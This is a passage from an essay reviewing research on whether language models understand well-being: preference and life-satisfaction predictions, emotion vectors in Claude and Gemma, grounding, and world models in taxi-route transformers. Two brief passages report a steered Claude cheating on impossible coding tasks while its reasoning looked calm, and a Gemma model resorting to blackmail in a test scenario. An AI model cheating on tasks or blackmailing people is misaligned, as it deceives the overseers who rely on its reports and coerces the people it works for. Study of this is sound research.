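5. **How goods depend on each other and on the facts.** Fixed weights miss the difference a co-author makes, and they count a visit the same on a day when she can't talk.
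6. **The order of events.** Adding up the stages of a life makes steady improvement equal to steady decline.
7. **A fixed point of reference.** Learned scores can show that one life is better than another without showing whether either is worth living.
8. **The source of disagreement.** A 73% vote could come from weak preferences, a firm division or people with no preference at all.
9. **How a person's behaviour relates to her good.** Without some assumption about this, skipping painkillers is equally good evidence that she wants a clear head and that she wants to avoid one.

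## What language models predict about lives and what they hold inside

Nobody designs a language model to meet these nine requirements, so researchers have to find out what it learned in training about good and bad lives. Some ask it to judge lives and compare its answers with people's. Others examine its activations for patterns that carry information about good and bad.

### Choosing between two lives

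In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. Each story described, in three to five paragraphs, the work, family, friendships and hobbies of someone who had died. The team began with 28 stories and randomly varied some details, including income, age at death (60 to 90) and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. A respondent might choose between a teacher who died at 84 and a better-paid engineer who died at 66. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. The team then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time.

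Two people who read about the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it had to answer at once, and about 68% when it could reason first. So GPT-5.4's answer predicts a stranger's choice slightly better than another person's choice does.

GPT-5.4 can beat a human guesser just by being less idiosyncratic, without knowing more than people do about what makes a life good. By the team's estimate, the more popular life in a pair gets about 71% of the choices on average. If 71 people out of 100 choose life A, two people picked at random will agree only about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), because either of them may be in the minority. A program that always picked the more popular life would agree with a randomly picked person 71% of the time.

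GPT-5.4 does seem able to predict which life most people prefer. After allowing for careless answers and real differences in taste, the team estimates that it picked the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered at once and 92% when it reasoned first. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be 100%. GPT-5.4 couldn't have copied the survey's results, because the team collected its answers before publishing those results. It must have relied on other writing, such as obituaries, novels and online discussions of career regrets.

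To test whether GPT-5.4 does more than pick the story that sounds more cheerful, the team calculated how much each of the 28 stories was worth in income, leaving aside the details that varied. A value of 0.5, for example, means that a story's people and events make up for an income about 40% lower than in the average story. The values for GPT-5.4 rose and fell with the values for people, almost exactly one for one when it answered immediately. That is hard to explain if it could only tell cheerful stories from gloomy ones. But a program might have learned from text roughly how warmly people write about a long marriage and about a high salary, which could produce similar results without any grasp of why a marriage matters.

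The next table shows how strongly some of the details affected GPT-5.4's choices, compared with their effect on people's.

| Detail | People | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longer life | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Which story came first | 1.00 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

People sometimes answer carelessly, which weakens every effect in their column, so ratios between rows are more informative than single entries. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its predictions gave a longer life about 45% more weight relative to income than people's choices did (1.84 ÷ 1.27). When it reasoned first, its predictions gave a longer life more than twice as much weight as people's choices did (2.02 ÷ 0.89). Only the second difference is too large to be explained by chance. Reasoning made GPT-5.4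 better at predicting choices but worse at matching the trade-offs behind them. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on intuition than on deliberation.

The table is worrying for the patient, who has to choose between more years and more comfort. Relative to a longer life, hardship at work counted only about half as much for GPT-5.4 as for people when the model answered at once, and about three quarters as much when it reasoned first. These ratios are rough, and the study can't show whether they carry over to pain. If they do, an adviser like GPT-5.4 would lean too far towards the longer life. Some stories included a sentence saying the person had been in good health until the final illness, but people's responses to it varied too much for a useful comparison.

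The last row shows that consistent answers need not be based on reasons. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction, even though the order has nothing to do with how good each life is.

Abdel Haq and colleagues say they make no claim about whether language models understand human preferences. Their results are good evidence that GPT-5.4 tracks what most Americans prefer, including roughly how much of one thing they would give up for another.

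### Guessing how satisfied people are

In other studies, models predict life satisfaction, which people rate by their own standards. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, used the answers that 64,000 people in 64 countries gave to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. They gave four models each person's age, education, health, income, sense of freedom and other details, and asked the models how satisfied that person was with life.

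On average, the models' predictions missed the person's own rating by between 1.57 and 1.80 points. A simple statistical formula, a *regression*, missed by 1.37. The difference of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married. But the comparison favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the ratings of 80% of the respondents before testing it on the rest, whereas the models were given none of them. The prompt also asked for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added slightly to the models' errors. Still, the regression's smaller error shows that the descriptions contained useful information that the models did not use.

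The models made consistent errors. They gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and to income, and too much to the importance people attached to democracy. Three of the four also gave too much weight to education. All of them exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction. Outsiders make a similar mistake about disability, possibly for the same reason, since much of what is written about illness comes from people who are well. An adviser with these habits would probably overestimate how unhappy the patient's pain made her and overlook how much she valued still being able to decide how to spend her day.

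The models also predicted too little difference between countries. Among people with similar incomes, health and jobs, average satisfaction in different countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, even though each description named the country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models missed this. The models' errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which probably contribute less to the text that models learn from.

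### Unicorns and dinosaurs

The same team tried to find out how the models reach their predictions. They gave the models fake research papers that linked invented habits to life satisfaction. In one version, people who listened to unicorn voices every day were more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion were less so. The models then had to predict the satisfaction of people with habits the papers didn't mention, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The descriptions of these habits fell between the original two in meaning.

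For three of the four models, the predictions changed gradually from one end of the series to the other. This pattern reversed when the researchers reversed the fake findings, and it didn't appear when the papers were about something unrelated. Predictions from the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, changed in the same direction, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on how similar the wording is rather than on conceptual understanding.

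That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If you read in a journal that listening to unicorns makes people happier, and you know nothing else about the matter, you could reasonably guess that listening to other mythical beings does too. The team treated any effect on the unmentioned habits as a mistake, but nobody knows the right answer for a habit that doesn't exist. A better test of whether a model relies only on wording would use two habits that sound alike but affect people differently, such as living alone by choice and living alone after a bereavement.

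Another of the team's experiments is more revealing because it tested whether a model could correct a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans, or more so. The researchers told it that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for the four countries improved but remained too high. Its predictions for other countries, including some in Latin America, also changed, and it seems to have shifted the weight it gave to facts such as income and health. A person who understood the correction might have revised some other beliefs too, but she would have needed a reason to change her mind about a Latin American country such as Colombia.

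### The variation that goes missing

The models in that study are now old, and some were small even then. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, this time to measure how much the predictions vary from person to person. Powdthavee calculated the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance from the average, within each of ten income groups and then averaged the results. On a scale from 1 to 10, this average was 2.168 points for people's own ratings and ranged from 0.864 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 1.642 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) for the models' predictions. The other four models were all close to 1.

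A good predictor's guesses should vary less than the ratings of the people it describes. Suppose half of all 40-year-old married nurses with two children rate their lives 5 and the other half rate them 9. If that description is all you have, your best guess is 7 for each of them, so your guesses don't vary at all. Powdthavee found that regressions fitted to the survey also reduced the variation. The low figures may only mean that the descriptions leave out much of what makes people satisfied, so they don't prove that a model represents people crudely.

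If satisfaction followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.168, someone who guessed the average for everybody would miss by about 1.7 points. This is only a rough guide, because the real ratings don't follow a bell curve exactly, but it suggests that the older models in the 2025 study did little better than a person who ignored the descriptions. Even the regression missed by 1.37 points, about 80% of the error from guessing the average.

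The newer models reproduced much of the pattern in how satisfaction varies. All six predicted higher average satisfaction for people with higher incomes, though their predictions rose with income somewhat more steeply than people's actual ratings. They also reproduced the less obvious fact that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people. The spread of people's ratings was about 45% above the average for all groups in the lowest income group and about 15% below it in the seventh income group. For Claude Sonnet 5, the spread was 58% above and 17% below its own average. None of the six matched the human pattern exactly. In the highest income group, for example, the spread of people's ratings was about average, but the spread of Claude's predictions was 22% above its own average.

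A model could have learned this pattern from published research on income and happiness, and simply made its answers for poor people more varied. To test this, Powdthavee took 2,000 of the respondents and gave each description to Claude Sonnet 5 ten times, changing only the person's income group. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points with each step up in income, but the spread of the predictions did not tend to fall overall. In another test, the descriptions left out income. The predictions still varied more for poor people than for rich people, and the gap was almost exactly as large as before.

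The pattern therefore came from the rest of each description, which covered details such as work, schooling, hardship and sense of control. This counts in the model's favour because it suggests that the model based each prediction on many details instead of a stereotype about the poor. But the regressions also reproduced much of the pattern, about as closely as most of the models did. A regression multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and nobody thinks it understands anything. So reproducing the pattern isn't evidence of understanding, although it is impressive that the models did so without being fitted to anyone's ratings of satisfaction.

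### From the average to one person

The patient needs an adviser who understands her own life rather than an average one. The evidence that language models can do this is much weaker. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked people to choose between the same two lives again four weeks later, and people made the same choice 74% of the time. A person's earlier choice therefore predicts her next one better than GPT-5.4 does, which is right 68% of the time. The gap is not large, but it reflects whatever stable preferences she has that differ from the majority's.

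The team tried to close the gap by telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as long life, money, work, hardship and risk. Neither addition meaningfully changed how well GPT-5.4 matched people's preferences.

There are at least two explanations. The details may not help much to predict which life someone will choose, since people often don't act on the values they declare in questionnaires. Or the details may be informative and GPT-5.4 may have failed to use them, like the models in Basu's pilot study, which always acknowledged a patient's values but often changed their advice only slightly. Fitting a regression to the same details could test this. If it predicted people's choices better than the majority preference alone, the second explanation would be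 right.

Powdthavee cites other research in which richer information about individuals restored much of the missing variation between them. The patient can give her adviser such information by telling it about her book, her son and her dread of hospitals. Still, the errors in the 2025 study were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower. The newer models broadly identified which income groups contain the most people with very low satisfaction, but often misjudged how many there were. A model trained on ordinary human writing may well make some of its largest errors about people in severe pain.

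### Directions for 171 emotions

All of these studies compare answers, but two systems can give the same answer for very different reasons. So Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The researchers began with a list of 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th word fragment onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is a direction in the model's activity that is typical of that emotion,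 which they call an *emotion vector*. They also removed patterns that were prominent when the model read emotionally neutral conversations, because those patterns probably have more to do with grammar or topic than with feeling.

To check whether a vector found in this way responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages that differed in little except a number. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the vector for "afraid" became more active and the vector for "calm" less so. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more. The vector for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg even though the user sounded just as cheerful, so it could not have been responding only to emotional words. The difference appeared only in the later stages of the model's processing,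 after it had combined the number with the rest of the message.

The researchers then used *principal component analysis* to study how the 171 vectors differ from one another. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which corresponds closely to valence. The second accounted for 15% and corresponds roughly to *arousal*, which is how intense or activated an emotion is. Rage and excitement are high in arousal, and serenity and nostalgia are low.

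Psychologists have long described human emotions with the same two dimensions. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81 and the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising. They expect that a much simpler program, given only the emotion words, might show a similar arrangement, and they treat the result mainly as a check that their vectors are sensible.

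### Changing a preference from the inside

A pattern that carries information about valence counts as an internal representation only if the model uses it. To test this, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair. They used its answers to give each activity an *Elo score*, a rating best known from chess. The difference between two activities' scores reflects how reliably Claude chose one over the other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The vector for "blissful" tended to be more active for activities that Claude preferred, while the vector for "hostile" tended to be more active for those it rejected.

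The researchers then repeated the comparisons, this time adding an emotion vector to Claude's activations while it read about half of the activities, a technique known as *steering*. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, the first change would turn an even choice between two activities into a preference of about 77% for the steered one, and the second would reduce it to about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more closely a vector had correlated with Claude's preferences before steering, the more it changed them.

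Steering may have only changed how Claude interpreted the text, as if the researchers had written "formatting data, blissfully". That would do little to weaken the result, because Claude would still be using information about how pleasant an activity is to choose between activities, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

The vectors influence behaviour as well as stated preferences. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, describes programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Adding the vector for "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. So a model's tone is a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. An AI adviser could write to the patient calmly and even-handedly while some internal pattern pushed it towards one of her options.

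Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say the effects don't imply that the model feels anything. They add that the mechanisms may be quite different from those in human brains. In particular, they found no sign that Claude has a lasting mood. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current phrase or the next one, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant that Claude is playing.

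The researchers also trained a program to detect emotions that a character has but doesn't show. It did well on invented conversations like those it had learned from. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little to do with emotion.

On Carruthers's theory, valence represents value and guides choice, learning and attention. The emotion vectors partly fit this description, because they carry information about good and bad and influence choices. The steering experiments didn't test whether the vectors guide learning. When a vector becomes active because a user is grieving, it represents something bad for the user, whereas valence in Carruthers's theory represents what is good or bad for the animal itself.

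Representing other people's feelings helps an adviser, provided it keeps track of whose they are. The researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When a later sentence referred back to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This would help an adviser distinguish the patient's relief at a shorter treatment from her son's fear of losing her.

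Representing the valence of an emotion is still far from representing the quality of a life. A heavily sedated patient is calm, which is pleasant, but she may be losing the afternoons she values most. Grief is unpleasant, yet few widows would take a pill that made them indifferent to their husbands' deaths. A hedonist could treat a representation of valence as the core of what an adviser needs. On the other accounts of well-being, it is one of several things the adviser needs. None of these experiments looked for a representation of how well a whole life is going.

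### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders can't examine the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers that make up the model. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, whose numbers Google has published. Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible, using 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This version of Gemma had been trained only to predict text, with no further training to act as an assistant or give answers that people liked.

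Valence was again the most important direction, accounting for 26.7% of the variation and correlating at 0.72 with people's ratings. Arousal's correlation of 0.67 was as high as in the original study, but arousal appeared only in the later stages of processing and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

Other work on open models agrees about valence but is less clear about arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) cites a study of two models in which the match with arousal depended more on the choice of stories than the match with valence did. In *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Gemma 4 31B, valence was the first direction at every stage of processing examined, but the second direction separated spiteful and stubborn states from peaceful ones. The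 project also tried steering the model in an invented scenario where it could resort to blackmail. It did so in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. With 100 trials in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Hollowell's result suggests that a model can learn to represent valence by predicting text. Gemma had never been trained on people's ratings of its answers, so its representation did not come from learning what pleases raters. Representing grief as bad helps a model predict what a grieving character will say next, and this seems to be enough for it to learn the distinction between good and bad. Later training probably affects how a model uses the representation. Anthropic reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, this training made states such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and intense states such as "enthusiastic"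 less active.

Hollowell also found that much of the arrangement exists before Gemma reads a sentence. A model starts with a list of numbers for each word fragment, which is the same wherever the fragment occurs. These lists alone gave a correlation of 0.48 with people's valence ratings. People use "joy" and "delight" in similar contexts, and "grief" and "despair" in others, so part of what looks like a map of human feeling is a record of which words occur together. The Tylenol messages are better evidence of more than word co-occurrence, because their wording hardly changes.

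Because Claude wrote the stories, the replication shows how Gemma represents emotions as Claude describes them, which may be more conventional than the way people describe their own. More than half of the vectors were most active on fragments that have no meaning of their own, and even in documents that named the emotion, activity peaked on its name only 6.1% of the time. This makes the vectors harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that they are faulty, since earlier research found that models sometimes store a summary of a passage's mood on a punctuation mark. Hollowell did not try steering, so the evidence that models use valence to choose between options still comes mainly from Anthropic's study of its own model.

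### What text carries and what it leaves out

Whether something is good or bad may simply be easy to learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people rate about 4,400 words. Both rated each word on many scales, such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is, how strongly people experience it by touch or taste, and how much it involves moving the legs.

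*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study, gives results for two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings of how good or bad things are had correlations above 0.90 with people's ratings. For movement of the feet and legs, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.58. The models generally matched people's ratings more closely on emotion and other abstract features than on the senses and movement. One would expect this if people often write about whether things are good but rarely mention that walking involves the legs.

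The patient's pain belongs partly to both groups. How bad it is falls under valence, which the models judged well, while what it feels like falls under bodily sensation. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on several of the bodily scales. On the scale for sensations inside the body, its ratings matched individual people's about as well as people's matched each other's. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved most on features connected with sight. Xu and colleagues suggest that the images helped, though the two models also differed in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which further training on some of people's ratings substantially improved a model's judgements of sensation. So the weakness in judging sensation doesn't seem to be a fixed limit for models without bodies.

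Like the explanations of colour that people born blind can give, these ratings show what someone can learn from others, but not whether the learner knows what any sensation is like. Rating "pain" as bad also takes little understanding of a life. A high correlation over thousands of words is evidence that a model tracks the usual value of things, but the ratings describe words, not the situations of particular people. A rating for "morphine" doesn't distinguish the patient it helps on a bad night from the neighbour who is addicted to it.

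### Knowing about feelings without bringing them up

An adviser must also think of the right considerations without being asked. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, studied this with abstract words such as "justice". They asked 21 models to list the first properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 words, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four groups: sensations and actions, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and mere associations between words.

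All the models produced more verbal associations than people and fewer feelings. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a sense of awe, while a model would be more likely to offer related words. The researchers also checked whether the words that made people think of feelings did the same for the models. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an expected correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

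The results were very different when the researchers asked the models directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, touch or morality. On 14 such scales, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, not far below the 0.89 expected between people, and larger models did better. In Gemma models, the researchers found internal features linked to sensations, inner states and social life. Strengthening these features made the models mention such things more often. The models therefore have much of the relevant information, but when answering freely, they don't use it as people do.

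The free lists may partly reflect how developers train chatbots to give clear, informative answers. A chatbot that has learned to explain words may list related terms where a person would mention a memory. If so, different instructions might remove much of the gap, and the gap would be weak evidence about what the models can understand.

The habit would still matter to the patient. If she asked only which treatment was better, the adviser might compare years of life and side effects but never raise her dread before each appointment. It might do this even if it could tell her, when asked, how much that dread should count. A doctor who knew her would probably ask about the dread, and her answer might change the recommendation.

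## Whether finding one's way among values amounts to understanding them

Suppose engineers correct this habit, so that the adviser asks patients what they dread and nearly everyone who consults it ends up with a choice that suits them. It would then have navigational competence about treatments, whether or not it grasped why some outcomes are better than others. Some philosophers think that enough of this competence amounts to understanding, and others think it proves nothing. Research on literal navigation helps here, because psychologists and computer scientists have found ways to test whether a traveller knows an area or only a route through it.

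### Routes and maps

A visitor who has memorised "left at the church, second right, blue door" will walk the same way as a neighbour who knows how the streets connect. If workmen close the second right, the neighbour takes another street and the visitor is lost. A closed road might therefore show which of them knows the area, when watching them on ordinary days wouldn't.

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. The rats learned to prefer the short path, and to take the medium one when the short path was closed near its start. When the experimenters closed the shared stretch, most of the rats turned back and took the long path, although their habit was to try the medium one next. Tolman later argued that rats form a *cognitive map*, an internal representation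 of how places connect, and use it to work out routes they haven't practised. Researchers still dispute how much of a rat's behaviour requires a map. Landmarks and habits can also guide rats, so a sensible detour is evidence of a map only if nothing simpler would produce it.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tried something similar with the kind of program that underlies chatbots. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in New York and worked out routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each route into a string of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east", and trained models on these strings alone to predict the next direction. One model was trained on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes under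 varying traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

Given new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. Of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

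They therefore used two stricter tests. The first, *compression*, uses two taxis that have reached the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, so the same onward routes are open to both. A model that always accepts the same onward routes for both taxis scores 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The second test, *distinction*, uses taxis at different corners. If ten onward routes are legal from the first corner but not from the second, and a model accepts only two of them for the first taxi while rejecting them for the second, it has found two of the ten differences and scores 0.2. The model trained on shortest routes averaged 0.2, while the random-wandering model scored almost exactly 1.

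The team also drew the street map that best fitted the routes generated by the random-wandering model. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

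Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn there was some chance that the taxi had to take a random legal turn instead of the one the model chose. The taxi could always still reach its destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
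| Shortest in varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The model that found the best routes under ordinary conditions had learned only from taxis that never made a wrong turn, and it was among the worst at recovering from one.

### Having a map and losing one's place

Vafa and colleagues concluded that all these models were far from recovering the true street map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the model trained on random wandering and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

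They extracted a typical pattern of activity for each intersection, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for each emotion. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. To find out whether the model used the patterns, the researchers edited its activations mid-ride, replacing the pattern for the taxi's real intersection with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In a sample of 200 edits, the model chose the right move from the false position 93% of the time, and it never chose that move without the edit. The model also contained something like a compass pointing towards the destination.

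The model failed because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can take over. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This fixed only some of the failures, and it did so by helping the model use a map it already had.

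The 2024 verdict still seems right about the models trained on shortest routes. The same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the model that found the shortest route 97% of the time. Training can also improve the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for models trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn.

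*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the original team's follow-up, studied planets instead of streets. The model learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. The team then trained it further on examples of gravitational force to see whether it would learn Newton's law, under which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. Its predictions for five groups of solar systems fitted five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal next moves.

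Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and the model started with no information that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. When Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited the model's input to the last few positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. With a longer history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. An ellipse predicts where a planet will be next month, but not what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

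Neither success nor failure on a task shows directly what a model has learned. A model that predicts orbits well may have learned the forces involved or just the shape of an ellipse. If a model gives bad directions, it may have no map, or it may have made a mistake in using the one it has.

### Blocked roads for an adviser

Manhattan has a street map that everyone accepts. Value may have something similar if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people learn a pattern in it that they can't state. The adviser's map would consist of reasons and how they bear on one another. For example, pain damages concentration, writing needs concentration, and for the patient the book is worth a good deal of discomfort.

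An adviser without such a map could still do well in ordinary cases. Many treatment decisions have more than one acceptable answer, so the adviser may lead most patients to an acceptable choice, just as a random player makes legal moves in the giant Connect Four because most moves are legal. We learn more about whether an adviser has a map from cases where the usual choice is unavailable.

An adviser that has only learned what patients prefer can go wrong when a patient is unusual or her circumstances change. Most people would accept a weaker sense of smell in return for less pain, so the adviser has learned to list this among the minor side effects, but to a perfumer it may be a serious loss. Or suppose the adviser has been recommending the longer life to a patient who needs eight years for her book, and she finishes it early. If it has only learned that she prefers more years, it will go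 on recommending them, whereas if it has grasped why she wanted them, it will at least ask what she wants the remaining time for.

Conflicts between goods are harder. If the patient moved in with her son, she would have company but lose some independence. An adviser that has learned "company is good" and "independence is good" as separate routes cannot tell which to follow when they lead in opposite directions. A friend who understood her would ask what she wants her independence for. If she mainly wants to write undisturbed, a room with a lock might preserve most of the independence she cares about.

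The taxi research suggests caution in interpreting an adviser's failure on one of these tests. The adviser may not grasp why smell could matter, or it may have failed to notice that a perfumer's work depends on it, as the nurse in the village understood dignity but misread the singing. An examiner can distinguish between these by telling the adviser that the perfumer's work depends on smell. If the adviser then rethinks her whole plan, including how long she could afford to stop working, it probably understood why smell could matter but had missed its importance in her case.

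### The man in the room

Searle would say that none of this bears on understanding. In his thought experiment of 1980, he is locked in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese symbols. People pass in pieces of paper. He looks up the shapes, copies out others as the rules direct and passes them back. The papers turn out to be questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs as follows:

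1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs a program.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and his notes together may understand Chinese, just as a brain does though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

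This answer isn't decisive. The man might have no idea how to treat back pain when asked in English, yet produce excellent advice in Chinese that he couldn't translate. He could now have two sets of abilities that are cut off from each other, and his sincere report about one may not be evidence about the other.

Searle's argument, if sound, applies to every word, so a machine would understand "bus" no better than "dignified". It therefore gives no special reason to doubt that machines can understand value. But suppose the Chinese question in his example comes from a patient with chronic pain. The man in the room has been in pain himself and would gladly help a stranger, but neither fact affects what he writes. Similarly, giving a machine feelings would not help it understand a patient unless those feelings were connected to its answers.

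### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that hardly calculates. Its makers have written down every sensible conversation that could fit within an hour. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, including questions about perfumers and finished books. Yet all the intelligence in its answers came from the people who wrote them. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

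Nobody could build this machine. If a patient can say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 30 turns, the table needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's example refutes the claim that the right behaviour logically guarantees understanding, but it leaves open whether behaviour is good evidence of understanding. Any adviser that could physically exist would have to answer most questions without stored answers, so it would need some general way of producing them. The shortest-route taxi model also had a general way of producing answers, and it found routes between places it had never seen paired even though its map was very poor. An adviser's success with new patients of a familiar kind would therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than its success with the equivalent of detours.

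### Competence as understanding

Daniel Dennett took the opposite view. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Comprehension, for him, comes in degrees and is built from many competences, none of which needs to comprehend anything. He thought Searle's story is convincing because we picture a few slips of paper. A rulebook that could answer every question would have to contain an enormous amount about the world, and it is much less obvious that a system using all of it would understand nothing.

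*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends a similar view of language models that work through a problem in writing. It argues that imitating the steps people take when they reason is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. This is plausible for arithmetic, since anyone who carries out all the steps of long division has divided. With advice, it matters more where the steps come from. An adviser could write "she needs eight years and the treatment leaves six, so she would not finish the book" because these facts led to its recommendation, or it could have settled on the recommendation first and added a plausible justification afterwards.

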